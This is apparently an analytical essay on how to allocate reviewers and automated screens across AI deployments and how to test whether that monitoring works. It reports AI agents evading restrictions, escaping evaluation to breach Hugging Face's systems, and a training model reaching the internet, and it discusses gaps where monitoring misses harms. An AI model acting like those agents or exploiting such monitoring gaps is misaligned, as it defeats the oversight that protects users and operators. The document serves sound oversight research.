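Reviewers work badly for a while after moving to an unfamiliar deployment, but the allocations so far have ignored this. They assume that if the estimate for the new web agent (D) rises on Friday, the monitor can give D more reviews on Monday without losing anything. If the monitor moves reviews after every change in its estimates, it can use most of its capacity while reviewers are still learning new deployments.

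### What a move costs

When a reviewer moves to a new deployment, learning what is normal there probably takes the most effort. A reviewer who has spent months on customer service (A) knows the refund limits, the promises the assistant may make, and the tone of an angry but harmless conversation. In D, the reviewer has to learn which sites the agent may open, which tool errors are routine, and when repeated attempts are an effort to get around a control. Until then, the reviewer will miss harms and escalate harmless transcripts.

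Reviewers also need access, which may require a new account, a training course or a customer's consent. Some customers' transcripts are never available to the developer. A team can keep reviewing its old deployment while it waits, so a delay need not reduce the number of reviews. But a delay makes the move less useful, because the estimate that prompted it gets older.

A screen needs a new threshold when it moves to a new deployment. For example, an agent that opens password files as part of its job will set off alarms that engineers tuned on a chat product. The team can immediately set the threshold to match its review capacity, but measuring how many harms that threshold misses requires known harmful examples, which a new deployment doesn't have.

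While the reviewers work on the new deployment, harms in the old one go unfound. Their knowledge of the old deployment also fades or goes out of date, so they have to relearn part of it when they return.

All this can be expressed as a number of lost reviews, s. A team that works at half its normal effectiveness for its first 400 reviews in a new deployment loses the equivalent of 200. The examples below assume s = 200, a fifth of the monitor's weekly capacity of 1,000. There seems to be no published measurement of s for people who review transcripts.

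Psychologists' experiments on task switching are a poor guide to s. Typically, people alternate between simple judgements, such as whether a digit is odd and whether it is greater than five, and each switch adds a fraction of a second to the next response, which hardly matters in a review that takes several minutes. Participants also usually practise both tasks beforehand, so the experiments leave out the learning period that makes reviewers slower and less accurate after a real move. A team can estimate its own s by comparing reviewers' speed and accuracy just after a move with the same measures a few weeks later.

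Setting up an automated investigator for D may take as long as training a person, because someone has to write the instructions and check that the investigator applies them properly. After that, the system can load the right instructions for each review, so switching between D and A takes little effort and doesn't make its reviews of either worse. A monitor that has both kinds of reviewer should therefore let the automated reviews follow the latest estimates and move people much less often. Screens that use little compute can run on every deployment at once, so they don't need to move.

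### Moving a testing team around Columbus

A field study from disease surveillance shows how much preparation moving a monitor can take. Rayo and colleagues ran 16 pop-up COVID-19 testing events in Columbus, Ohio, between August and October 2021. They first used mobile-phone data to choose 30 busy places. Volunteers visited each one to check its opening hours, accessibility and parking, and the city's neighbourhood liaisons advised on which sites would attract people. Each event lasted about four hours and needed two university volunteers and two members of the National Guard, which required at least three days' notice. The number of tests per event still ranged from 0 to 56.

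The researchers used Thompson sampling to choose where the whole team would go next. The notice period kept the algorithm from using each day's results to pick the next day's site. An AI company can avoid this problem by arranging reviewers' access to its deployments before they need it.

The study shows that such a scheme can run, but it cannot show that the algorithm found more cases than another way of choosing sites would have. The team spent most of the three months trying out sites, and the algorithm chose only four visits near the end. Each was to a different library branch, so nobody knows whether the algorithm would have settled on a productive one. Infections in the city were also changing at the time, and there was no second team choosing sites in another way for comparison.

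The numbers are also small. The paper's text gives 20 positive results from 405 tests, while one of its tables gives 22 from 408. In the final two-week period, when the algorithm was choosing, 5.7% of tests were positive, against 5.4% over the whole study. Rayo and colleagues say that measuring effectiveness would take a large cluster-randomised trial, which would randomly assign whole areas to one method or another.

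### The break-even stay

A monitor that stays where it is for its next n reviews finds n × old rate harms on average. If it moves, it loses s reviews and finds (n − s) × new rate. Moving therefore finds more harms when

n > s × new rate / (new rate − old rate).

Moving from the coding agent (C), where 1 transcript in 2,000 is harmful, to D, where 1 in 500 is, breaks even after 200 × 0.002/0.0015, or 267 reviews. At 1,000 reviews a week, that takes less than a day and a half. If the new rate were 0.0006 and the old one 0.0005, breaking even would take 1,200 reviews.

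A team that intends to come back has to learn twice, which doubles the break-even point.

| New rate as a multiple of the old | Break-even stay (reviews) | Break-even absence if the team will return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 1.5 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 (C to D) | 267 | 533 |
| 40 (A to D) | 205 | 410 |

When harm rates differ greatly, the reviews lost in moving the monitor hardly matter, provided the difference lasts longer than s reviews. If engineers are going to fix a fault in D within a day whatever the monitor does, a day's reviews will not make up for those lost in moving there. As the difference in harm rates shrinks, the number of reviews needed to break even grows very quickly, and estimates of rare harms are seldom good enough to tell a rate of 0.0006 from one of 0.0005.

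If the aim is to prevent damage, monitoring a deployment with half the harm rate of another but ten times the preventable damage per harm scores five times as high in the formula.

A team can move only some of its reviewers. If four reviewers each do 250 reviews a week and each would lose 50 by moving, one can go to D while the other three keep monitoring C. The reviewer who moves breaks even after 67 reviews, which takes the same day and a half.

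### When the new rate is uncertain

The formula also works with an expected rate, as long as the monitor will stay in place whatever happens. Uncertainty about the rate becomes an advantage if the decision to stay can be changed later.

A monitor in C could move to a new deployment, E. E's rate has a three-in-four chance of being 0.0002 and a one-in-four chance of being 0.0018, so its expected rate is 0.0006. Over the next ten weeks, the monitor would find an average of 5.0 harms if it stayed in C and 5.9 if it moved to E permanently. If it moved to E for a week and stayed there only if it found a harm that week, it would find an average of 6.8, even though returning to C uses up another 200 reviews.

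The trial week is useful because its 800 effective reviews have a 76% chance of finding a harm if E is dangerous and only a 15% chance if it isn't. If both possible rates were lower, the trial would be much less useful because it would nearly always find no harms. The result also helps only if there is time to act on it. If a contract ends in one week, for example, moving the monitor finds an expected 0.48 harms, while leaving it in place finds 0.50.

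The rates in the formula should be the combined estimates described earlier, because a deployment that has just attracted attention often looks worse than it is.

### How often to rotate

Some monitors have to visit every deployment in turn, for example because one specialist team serves them all. The more often the team moves, the less it reviews. Suppose it has time for 4,000 reviews over four weeks, and each move takes as long as 200 reviews. If it visits all four deployments every week, it makes 16 moves and has time for only 800 reviews. If it spends a week in each, it can do 3,200, but each deployment then goes three weeks without a visit.

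The table compares four rotations. The last two columns give the average delay before the team finds a new harm that starts at a random time in one of the deployments and affects either 1 in 100 or 1 in 500 of its transcripts.

| Rotation | Useful reviews in four weeks | Average finds | Weeks away between visits | Delay, 1 in 100 (weeks) | Delay, 1 in 500 (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four every week | 800 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
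| Two a week | 2,400 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| One a week | 3,200 | 2.2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One a fortnight | 3,600 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The weekly tour is by far the worst choice for the rarer harm. The team is never away for long, but each visit contains only 50 useful reviews, which would find a 1-in-500 harm about one time in ten. Longer stays find more harms in total. They also shorten the delay before a harm is found, until the longer wait between visits outweighs the benefit. The stay that minimizes the delay is longer for rarer harms, because each visit needs more reviews to have a good chance of finding one.

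These figures assume that the full 200 reviews are lost on every arrival, which is too pessimistic for short absences because reviewers who were in A last week still remember it. If only 50 reviews were lost on a return within a week, the weekly tour would also leave 3,200 useful reviews, and its average delay for a 1-in-100 harm would fall to 0.6 weeks. The loss after absences of different lengths is therefore worth measuring before choosing a rotation.

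A team that can split up should consider not rotating. Four reviewers with one deployment each would keep all 4,000 reviews, find 2.75 harms in four weeks, and detect the two new harms after 0.4 and 2 weeks on average. However, nobody could cover for a colleague who is ill, and the monitor stays equally divided among the deployments unless a reviewer moves. Four reviewers covering forty deployments would still have to rotate to some extent.

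### Why switching makes learning slower

Decision theorists measure how well a rule learns by its *regret*, which is its total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight. For a monitor, regret could be the number of harms it missed by not spending the whole period in the best deployment. If switching between options adds no loss, the best rules keep worst-case regret over T rounds to the order of T^(1/2).

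In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that adding a one-unit penalty for every switch raises the regret over T rounds from about √T to about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the regret over a million rounds is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, explain the reason with two options. The losses of both drift up and down together at random, but one option is always better by T^(−1/3). Someone who stays with one option sees only the drift and learns nothing about the difference. The argument then has three steps:

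1. Comparing the options across a switch gives a noisy measure of the gap between them. Detecting a gap of size g takes about 1/g² such comparisons, which is T^(2/3) here.
2. A player who switches that often pays T^(2/3) in switching costs.
3. A player who switches much less often cannot identify the better option, and so loses about T^(−1/3) in each of T rounds, which again adds up to T^(2/3).

Something similar could happen to a monitor when a company updates the model behind several deployments. Reviewers in deployment C see more harms, but they cannot tell from C alone whether deployment D has worsened by the same amount.

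Working in blocks is enough to reach the T^(2/3) rate. The player divides the T rounds into blocks of length B, chooses one option for each block and treats the block as a single large round. There are T/B blocks, so an ordinary bandit algorithm has a regret of about (T/B)^(1/2) blocks. Each block is worth up to B, so this is (TB)^(1/2) in the original units. The player also switches at most T/B times. The total is about

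(TB)^(1/2) + T/B,

and the two parts are equal when B = T^(1/3). Over a million rounds, the blocks should be about 100 rounds long, and each part comes to 10,000. If a switch costs s units instead of one, the best block length grows in proportion to s^(2/3), so doubling the cost makes the blocks about 1.6 times as long.

Without blocks, standard algorithms can switch far too often. Dekel and colleagues show that any algorithm that achieves T^(1/2) regret without switching costs can be forced into nearly T switches. Thompson sampling also switches often in practice. With the shares it gave the four deployments earlier, a separate draw for each review would move the reviewer to a different deployment about two times in three. A monitor can avoid this by making one draw a week for each reviewer, much as the Columbus team made one for each event.

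The T^(2/3) rate applies only when the player sees just the result of the chosen option. If the player also sees what every other option would have produced, regret stays on the order of T^(1/2) despite the switching cost, because the player can learn about other options without moving. A monitor with automated screens on every deployment falls between these two cases. A sudden rise in D's flags gives reviewers some evidence about D while they stay in C, though the screens don't show how many harms the team would find in D. The more a team would lose by moving, the more screening it should be willing to do on the deployments it isn't reviewing.

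### A refinement from November 2026

Until recently, the best upper and lower limits on this regret differed by a factor of about log T. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, a preprint, closes the gap. With K options, the worst-case regret is of the order of

K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K),

or T if that is smaller. For four options and a million rounds, the logarithmic term is about five, so simple blocks are not quite the best method.

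Gan's algorithm still works in blocks, but it picks two candidate options for each block and switches between them at a random time. It gives the most weight to results close to the switch, because whatever affects both options has had little time to change between the last result before the switch and the first one after it. Comparing those two results therefore gives a better measure of how the options differ. The algorithm also makes occasional detours to another option, which are more likely after a large loss. It makes at most four switches in a block.

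The proof concerns how fast regret grows and does not specify the constants, so a real team should not expect to do five times better. When harms are rare, the last 20 reviews in C and the first 20 in D will almost always be clean, so comparing them reveals nothing. The idea is more useful for common signals, such as minor violations. A team that moves from C to D could compare the two deployments' violation rates in the days around the move, instead of comparing D this month with C last quarter.

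All these results assume that the losses were fixed in advance, even if an opponent chose them. People who misuse AI systems may instead react to what the monitor does. As Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note, an opponent who can respond without restriction to every past move can make regret grow in proportion to T, whatever the switching rule.

### When harm rates stay fixed

The regret guarantee is much better if each option has a fixed rate and every result is an independent draw from it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that regret can then stay close to T^(1/2) with on the order of log log T switches. For a million rounds, log log T is under three, before constants.

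In the long run, the cost of switching disappears from the optimum altogether. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, derive this as a special case of a more general result, and it matches one that Agrawal and colleagues published in 1988. A good learner has to try an inferior option with rate p about

ln T / [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

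times, where q is the rate of the best option. The switching cost appears nowhere in this formula. The learner can gather the visits into a few long stays, and as the stays lengthen, the cost of moving between them becomes negligible beside the cost of the visits themselves.

For rare harms, though, exploration shrinks to a small share of reviews only after many years. Taken at face value, the formula requires a monitor with 52,000 reviews in a year to use about 6,100 on A, 8,100 on general chat (B) and 13,400 on C, more than half its capacity, just to establish that D is the worst. After ten years, the share would be about 6%, but hardly any AI deployment keeps the same harm rate that long. A monitor can still apply one lesson from the theory by doing its exploratory reviews of a stable deployment in one long visit instead of many short ones.

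### Deployments that change while nobody looks

A deployment can become dangerous while the monitor is elsewhere. Theorists call this kind of problem a *restless bandit*. In the classical bandit problem, an option changes only when it is chosen. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews how the two differ. In the classical problem, if the player chooses one option at a time, each option can be assigned a number called the Gittins index. Always choosing the option with the highest index maximises the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each option's index depends only on that option, so the calculation remains manageable however many options there are.

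Peter Whittle proposed a similar index for restless options in the 1980s. Imagine paying the monitor a subsidy λ for every period in which it leaves a given deployment alone. It would then choose whether to visit so as to maximise the average of

reward + λ × (1 if it stays away, 0 if it visits).

A deployment's Whittle index is the subsidy for staying away that would make visiting and staying away equally good. If a visit is likely to find a lot, it takes a large subsidy to make staying away worthwhile, so the deployment has a high index and gets the next visit. The definition works only if raising the subsidy never makes a deployment worth visiting when it wasn't before. Even then, the index rule is generally not optimal, though it often does well in practice. There is probably no efficient way to find the optimum in general.

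AI monitoring most resembles a version of the problem in which each option's state is also hidden until someone looks. Guha, Munagala and Shi (2007), in *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems*, study options that switch at random between a good state, which yields a reward, and a bad one, which yields nothing. One example is a drone visiting places where something interesting may be happening. Their index rule is guaranteed to collect nearly half the reward of the best possible policy, and they extend the approach to switching costs. These were the first guarantees of any kind for such problems. The paper also gives a machine-maintenance problem in which the Whittle index performs worse and worse as the number of options grows.

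Wang, Nazarathy and Taimre (2021), in *The Value of Information and Efficient Switching in Channel Selection*, add a cost for every switch. They model identical communication channels, each of which is good for a fraction γ of the time. The switching cost c is measured relative to the reward a good channel yields over the average length of a bad spell. Switching is worthwhile when c < γ if the player can see every channel, but only when c < γ² if the player can see just the current one.

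In monitoring, the "good" state is the one in which reviewers find harms. If deployments have quiet spells averaging 18 weeks and harmful spells averaging 2, they spend a tenth of their time in harmful spells (γ = 0.1). With reliable alerts from every deployment, a move is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 weeks of work, or 1,800 reviews. Without alerts, the limit is a tenth of that, 0.01 × 18 = 0.18 weeks or 180 reviews, because a blind move reaches a deployment in a harmful spell only one time in ten. If a move takes the same work as 200 reviews (s = 200), the team should therefore move only if it has reliable alerts.

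That last piece of advice works if the only goal is to maximise finds over the long run. It would be terrible for discovering new harms across all the deployments, because the monitor would never visit three of them. The model also makes monitoring look easier than it is, because it assumes that the player sees a channel's state on arrival. Reviewers need about 300 clean reviews to be fairly sure that a deployment isn't in a spell with a harm rate of 1 in 100.

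Wang and colleagues compare two simple ways to limit switching. *Call-gapping* sets a minimum stay on a channel, and *cool-off* sets a minimum absence before the player may return to one. Under both, the player leaves only when the current channel is bad, so a monitor stays as long as it is still finding harms. The policies are identical with two channels, and cool-off seems to do better with more, although the evidence is numerical.

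A minimum absence makes sense because a deployment that was quiet yesterday is probably still quiet today. If reviewers left it in a quiet spell t weeks ago, the chance that it is now in a harmful one is

γ(1 − e^(−t/(γm))),

where m is the average length of a quiet spell. In the example, this chance is 4.3% after one week, 8.1% after three and 9.6% after six, and it never exceeds 10%. A team that comes back after a week has less than half the chance of finding trouble that a longer wait would give it, while waiting beyond three weeks adds little. The right absence depends entirely on how fast deployments change, which a monitor can estimate roughly from how often its models, tools and permissions change.

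### When some moves cost more than others

So far every move has had the same switching cost, but moving from C to D should be easier than moving from A to D, because C and D are both agents and their transcripts look alike. *A Linear Programming Relaxation and a Heuristic for the Restless Bandits Problem* (Le Ny, Dahleh and Feron, 2018) allows a different switching cost for every pair of sites. Its motivating application is aerial surveillance, where the costs are travel distances.

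An exact solution would have to consider every combination of site conditions and team positions, and the number of combinations explodes as sites are added. The researchers instead solve an easier problem in which some of the constraints hold only on average. It is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are sums of variables multiplied by constants, and a desktop computer solved it for 30 sites in about 20 minutes. The solution gives an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. It also gives an estimate of how much each site will be worth in future, which the heuristic uses to choose the move with the highest value of

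reward now − cost of the move + discounted future value.

They compared this heuristic with a greedy rule that ignores future value. In one case with high switching costs, the heuristic scored 165 and the greedy rule 115, with an upper limit of 165.7. They had designed that case to make the greedy rule do badly, by placing slightly better rewards at remote sites where they soon ran out. In another case with high switching costs, the scores were 47 and 38, with a limit of 62.8. But in a case with no switching costs the greedy rule scored higher, 205 to 198, and with 30 sites the two were practically equal. Looking ahead seems to help most when switching costs are high and a site's attraction is short-lived, like a burst of incidents that will be over by the time the reviewers are familiar with the site.

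The method would be hard to use directly for monitoring because it requires the current condition of every site and the probability of each change, and neither is known. It is still useful to consider that the effort of a move depends on both where it starts and where it ends. If moving from C to D takes 100 reviews and moving from A to D takes 300, reviewers from C should go first, and a rotation should put similar deployments next to each other.

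### A rule for moving people

No one seems to have tested a switching rule on AI deployments, so the numbers here come from the running example. Readers should replace them with numbers for their own monitors.

If each move takes the time of s reviews, and the team is willing to lose at most a share f of monitoring time to moves, the monitor should stay at each deployment for at least s/f reviews. With s = 200 and f = 20%, that is 1,000 reviews, or one week. The team should compare the current deployment with the others at the end of the stay rather than every morning.

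**Margin.** The new deployment must look harmful enough to make up for the reviews lost in moving. If the team plans to be away for N reviews and then return, the new rate has to be at least N/(N − 2s) times the old one, which is 1.67 for one week and 1.11 for four. Estimates of rare harms are rough, so it is sensible to require a factor of two for a one-week move. By the combined estimates given earlier, D looked three times as harmful as C, so a team in C should move to D. C looked only 1.4 times as harmful as B, so a team in B should stay. Without a margin, chance changes in the estimates could send the team back and forth between two similar deployments every week.

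These two conditions alone would leave the team in D indefinitely, so the monitor also needs a limit on how long it can be away from each of the other deployments. The minimum of 50 random reviews a week suggested earlier makes little sense if people have to move to do them. Visiting A, B and C every week and then returning to D would use 950 of the week's 1,000 reviews. Visiting each once every six weeks, with 300 useful reviews per visit, would use 1,700 of the 6,000 available over that period. Automated investigators that already have instructions for all four deployments could do the same work with 900 reviews.

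**Override for severe alerts.** Some alerts should interrupt a stay at once, and the monitor should list them in advance. An alert that an agent has used someone else's credentials or switched off security monitoring is an obvious candidate. Sending all four reviewers out of D and back loses 400 reviews, which would have found 0.8 of a harm on average. Sending one loses 100 reviews, or 0.2 of a harm. If only 1 alert in 27 is genuine, as in the screening example at the start, sending one reviewer is worthwhile when the suspected harm would do more than about five times as much preventable damage as an ordinary harm in D. Sending all four requires more than 20 times as much. One reviewer should therefore go first, preferably someone who has worked on that deployment before. The others should follow only if that reviewer confirms the harm and finds more than one person can handle.

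## Checking whether the allocation works

Monitoring teams don't see the harms they miss, so they cannot tell directly whether their reviews are going to the right deployments. The figures they have can improve while their monitoring gets worse.

### Measures that mislead

A high yield can come from repeatedly finding a known problem. When a shared prompt raises the harm rate in general chat (B) to 1 in 100, 1,000 weekly reviews there find ten harms on average, five times as many as in the new web agent (D). But once engineers know about the prompt, they learn almost nothing from the next ten. A better measure is how many previously unknown causes reviewers have found, and how many of those led to a repair. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one such find. An agent repeatedly tried to get around a restriction, and OpenAI discovered that the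 wording of its own instructions had encouraged this. New wording made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

A fall in incidents may mean fewer harms or fewer reviews, so the monitor should compare harms found per review. That rate also varies by chance. If 4,000 monthly reviews of D find eight harms on average, about one month in ten will produce four or fewer with no change in D. OpenAI also points out that safeguards that block an action limit what the company can learn about how the model would behave without them. Incidents can therefore fall while the model's tendency to cause them stays the same.

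Finding no incidents is weak evidence if reviewers read very little. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic samples 0.2% of some of its traffic for review, and that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. At that rate, the chance that at least one transcript from an incident is reviewed is 2% if the incident spans ten transcripts and 18% if it spans a hundred.

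Average detection delay includes only detected harms. This is why the fixed sites in the Cambridge outbreak simulation had a short average delay (0.076 weeks) even though they detected only 20.5% of outbreaks. Xiao and colleagues report that the fixed sites also produced the least accurate estimates of infection, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the adaptive rules.

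One remedy is to count each miss as a long delay. *Constructing Rigorous and Broad Biosurveillance Networks for Detecting Emerging Zoonotic Outbreaks* uses simulated epidemics to choose surveillance sites in Nigeria, and records a delay of 30 days if a disease takes too long to reach a site. If each miss in the Cambridge simulation counts as ten weeks, the average delay is about 8.0 weeks for fixed sites, 4.7 for random visits and 2.7 for the rule that detected the most outbreaks. Ten weeks is arbitrary, but random visits have a shorter average delay than fixed sites with any penalty above about 2.6 weeks.

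Another remedy is to report both the share of harms detected and the delay in detecting them, then study the ones missed. *Surveillance Strategy in Duck Flocks Vaccinated against Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Virus* does this with 5,000 simulated outbreaks. For the outbreaks that no strategy detected, it records how many ducks caught the virus, how long the outbreak lasted and whether infected ducks remained when the production cycle ended. A company could keep a similar record of harms it learned of only later.

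For the first few weeks, a new allocation rule also seems to catch harms faster than it does. If the monitor adopted the rule four weeks ago, every harm that has started and been discovered since then was found in under four weeks, and the harms that take longer to find aren't in the data yet.

### Replaying recorded incidents

The cheapest check is to apply a new allocation to old incidents. The monitor goes back to the week before each incident, works out the allocation from what it knew then, and calculates the chance that reviewers would have opened a harmful transcript. If a deployment produced V transcripts that week, k of them harmful, n random reviews would have found at least one with probability

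1 − (1 − n/V)ᵏ.

Suppose an incident left 100 harmful transcripts among D's 50,000. An equal split, with 250 reviews in D, would have had a 39% chance of catching it that week. The allocation based on the combined estimates described earlier, with 621 reviews in D, would have had a 71% chance.

*Allocating limited surveillance effort for outbreak detection* tests several methods of choosing where to look for foot-and-mouth disease, using outbreaks recorded from 2007 to 2012. For each pair of consecutive months, it counts how many of the second month's outbreaks each method would have detected. When surveillance effort was high, methods based on the network of connections between places detected 5–10% more outbreaks than a method based on distance.

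Replay tends to favour whatever rule produced the records. Suppose the monitor replays the four harms from the earlier comparison, three in B and one in the coding agent (C). If B and C have equal traffic, the replay favours the incident rule over the risk ranking by nearly three to one, although the risk ranking finds more harms. The records contain no harms from D because reviewers had hardly looked there. The monitor can reduce this bias by replaying only incidents from random reviews or from people outside the monitoring team.

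When OpenAI replayed the July 2026 Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today. That would have left people plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay is better evidence that the company has closed a known gap than that the system would catch an unfamiliar escape. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation of the result.

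The problem may have been mostly that monitoring did not cover those evaluations. OpenAI claimed in its technical report on the incident that its existing production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, switching monitoring on would have mattered more than improving it.

An alert is also only useful if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. On-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Moving reviews between deployments would not have changed that decision, so monitoring teams should measure the time from alert to action separately from the time taken to raise the alert.

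OpenAI's response was faster in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI, its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened containment. This incident is better evidence than a replay because it tested the monitors and the people together under live conditions. But it is only one success, and it doesn't show how many similar incidents the monitors missed. It also happened in frontier training, the only workload whose alerts can page someone at any hour, so people are unlikely to respond as quickly to alerts from other workloads.

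### Planting known cases

Replay depends on harms that someone has already found. To measure what replay misses, a monitoring team can insert its own harmful transcripts into the traffic and count how many its reviewers report. If they report 28 of 40, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%.

Planting test cases in the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. Planting them in the original traffic also tests the screen and the allocation. The best test of the allocation is to simulate incidents that start at random times in random deployments. The testers know when each incident started, so they can measure how long it took to detect and count the ones that were missed.

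In a similar test from public health, *in silico Surveillance* (Lewis, Eubank and colleagues, 2013) evaluated six surveillance systems using 100 years of influenza-like illness simulated in a detailed model of Boston. Because the illness spread through simulated people and places, its cases clustered realistically. A planted AI incident should also have realistic structure, such as several attempts from one account or the same fault in every product that uses a certain tool.

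Planting too many cases makes reviewers look better than they are, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Planting 40 cases in a week's 1,000 reviews would make at least 4% of the queue harmful. Planting five a week would keep the share near 1 in 200, still more than twice D's true rate, but reaching 40 would take eight weeks. The monitor also has to exclude planted cases from its incident counts, or the incident rule will send reviewers to investigate them.

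The larger problem is that planted cases resemble failures somebody has already imagined. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. The company said the test was easier for the monitor than real deployments in several respects, Tarre reports. Test cases can still be useful for comparing monitors, though the comparisons need care. In later tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than monitors built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, according to Diario TI. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the difference came from optimising the monitoring instructions for Sol.

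Auditor agents can make the cases more varied. OpenAI uses them to provoke failures and then checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain what the model did. The model produces these failures itself, though in an artificial situation, so they are probably a harder test than transcripts a person has written to look harmful.

### Comparing finds with independent reports

People outside the monitoring team sometimes notice harm before the team does. Hugging Face published an account of the July attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's employees found clues in their own logs over the following weekend, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The team should therefore check every outside report of harm against its own records and, if the harm isn't recorded there, find out why it was missed.

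OpenAI's results from March 2026 look much better on this measure. After five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, the company said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. How much this proves depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of harms the monitor misses (its false-negative rate), but only for the kinds of harm that employees notice and report. OpenAI said that it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic. Like the July replay and the September detection, these results are the company's own account.

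When two channels each find some harms, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. Suppose reviewers find 40 harms in a deployment and users report 30, of which 12 are the same. The reviewers found 12 of the 30 that users reported, or 40%. If they found the same share of all harms, their 40 finds are 40% of the total, which must be 100. In general,

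estimated total = (found by first channel × found by second channel) / found by both.

The two channels found 58 different harms between them, out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because only 12 harms turned up in both channels, and the 95% range for the total is about 65 to 130.

The method assumes that a harm that one channel finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. In practice, reviewers and users tend to notice the same easy cases, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 200 harms, 50 obvious and 150 subtle:

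| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Found by reviewers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reported by users | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by both, on average | 12 | 0.7 | 12.7 |

The formula gives 40 × 30/12.7, or about 95, less than half the true number. Harms that neither channel can detect do not affect the estimate, so it would be the same even if there were another thousand of them.

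Estimating obvious and subtle harms separately would fix this in principle, but the overlap among subtle harms will usually be zero or one case, which is too few for a useful estimate. The monitor should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum. Even then, it must exclude harms that reviewers found only because a user had reported them, since these inflate the overlap.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens when reviewers spend most of their time in D and most user reports come from customer service (A), because the overlap will be small. Making a separate estimate for each deployment avoids this. Careful matching also helps, because the overlap shrinks when the monitor fails to connect two descriptions of the same harm.

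OpenAI's March result shows that the formula can mislead. If the monitor caught every harm that employees reported, the number found by both equals the number reported. The estimated total then equals the number the monitor found, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. A more cautious interpretation is that employees reported only harms that were easy for the monitor to catch.

### Auditing unflagged traffic

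Reviewers can estimate how many harms the screen misses by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, weighted as described earlier. The estimate includes kinds of harm that nobody has reported or imagined, as long as the reviewers recognise them.

For rare harms, the sample has to be very large. In the earlier example, the screen on B missed 40 harmful transcripts a week among about 990,000. An audit of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would have an 11% chance of finding one. If it found none, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 1 in 1,000, which allows for almost 1,000 missed harms a week. Such an audit can show that a screen has failed badly, such as by not working in one language, but it can't show that the screen is working well.

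OpenAI's random 5% sample measures only the harms that the probes miss but the language model catches, so harms that both miss stay hidden. To look for those, people should also read some of the transcripts the model cleared.

The monitor should also compare the number of transcripts each deployment produces with the number it screens, which takes no reviews. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research later found that about 10% may have gone unmonitored between May and July, though the March figure may have been right when OpenAI published it. Counting regularly would show when such a figure is no longer true.

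### Running two rules side by side

The most direct way to compare two allocation rules is to use each one to assign half of the review and monitoring capacity over the same period, then count the harms found under each. This tests both rules on the same users, models and faults. Each rule should use only the harms found with its own half of the capacity, since a rule based on recent incidents would otherwise benefit from the other half's exploration.

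Comparing two allocations this way takes a long time when harms are rare. On average, 1,000 reviews found 1.4 harms when allocated by the combined estimates and 0.69 when split equally. If each allocation got 500 reviews a week, the two together would find about one harm a week. It would take about 70 finds, or well over a year, to have an 80% chance of showing that a twofold difference isn't due to luck. For a 10% difference, it would take about 3,500 finds, or more than 60 years.

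Screening makes the comparison practical. If reviewers in both halves read flagged transcripts and find 16 harms per 1,000 reviews in one half and 8 in the other, six weeks is enough time to compare the rules. Reviewers can also use the monitor to compare the rules on milder harms, though the rule that works better for those may not work better for severe harms.

A parallel test also can't measure how much damage each rule would have prevented alone, because once engineers repair a fault found under one rule, it can't be found under the other. Rules that are updated from their own results also improve more slowly with half the reviews. A company with forty deployments could instead randomly assign each one to a rule, but four deployments are too few for that.

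### When no allocation is good enough

Sometimes every allocation rule performs badly. *Development of a stochastic agent-based model to evaluate surveillance strategies* tested several ways of sampling pig farms for a new strain of a virus, including one that focused on high-risk breeding herds. All of them had fairly low average sensitivity over about three years.

A monitor can find this out in advance by calculating how many reviews its aim requires. For a 95% chance of catching a harm within four weeks at A's rate of 1 in 20,000, the team would have to review 15,000 random transcripts a week, fifteen times its capacity. With the screen described earlier, reviewing about 190 flagged transcripts a week would be enough, provided the screen recognises the harm. If it doesn't, the company needs far more capacity or has to restrict the deployment, for example by removing its access to payments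 or requiring a person to approve each one. The company also has to restrict the deployment when even one harm would be unacceptable, because these reviews happen only after the harm has occurred.

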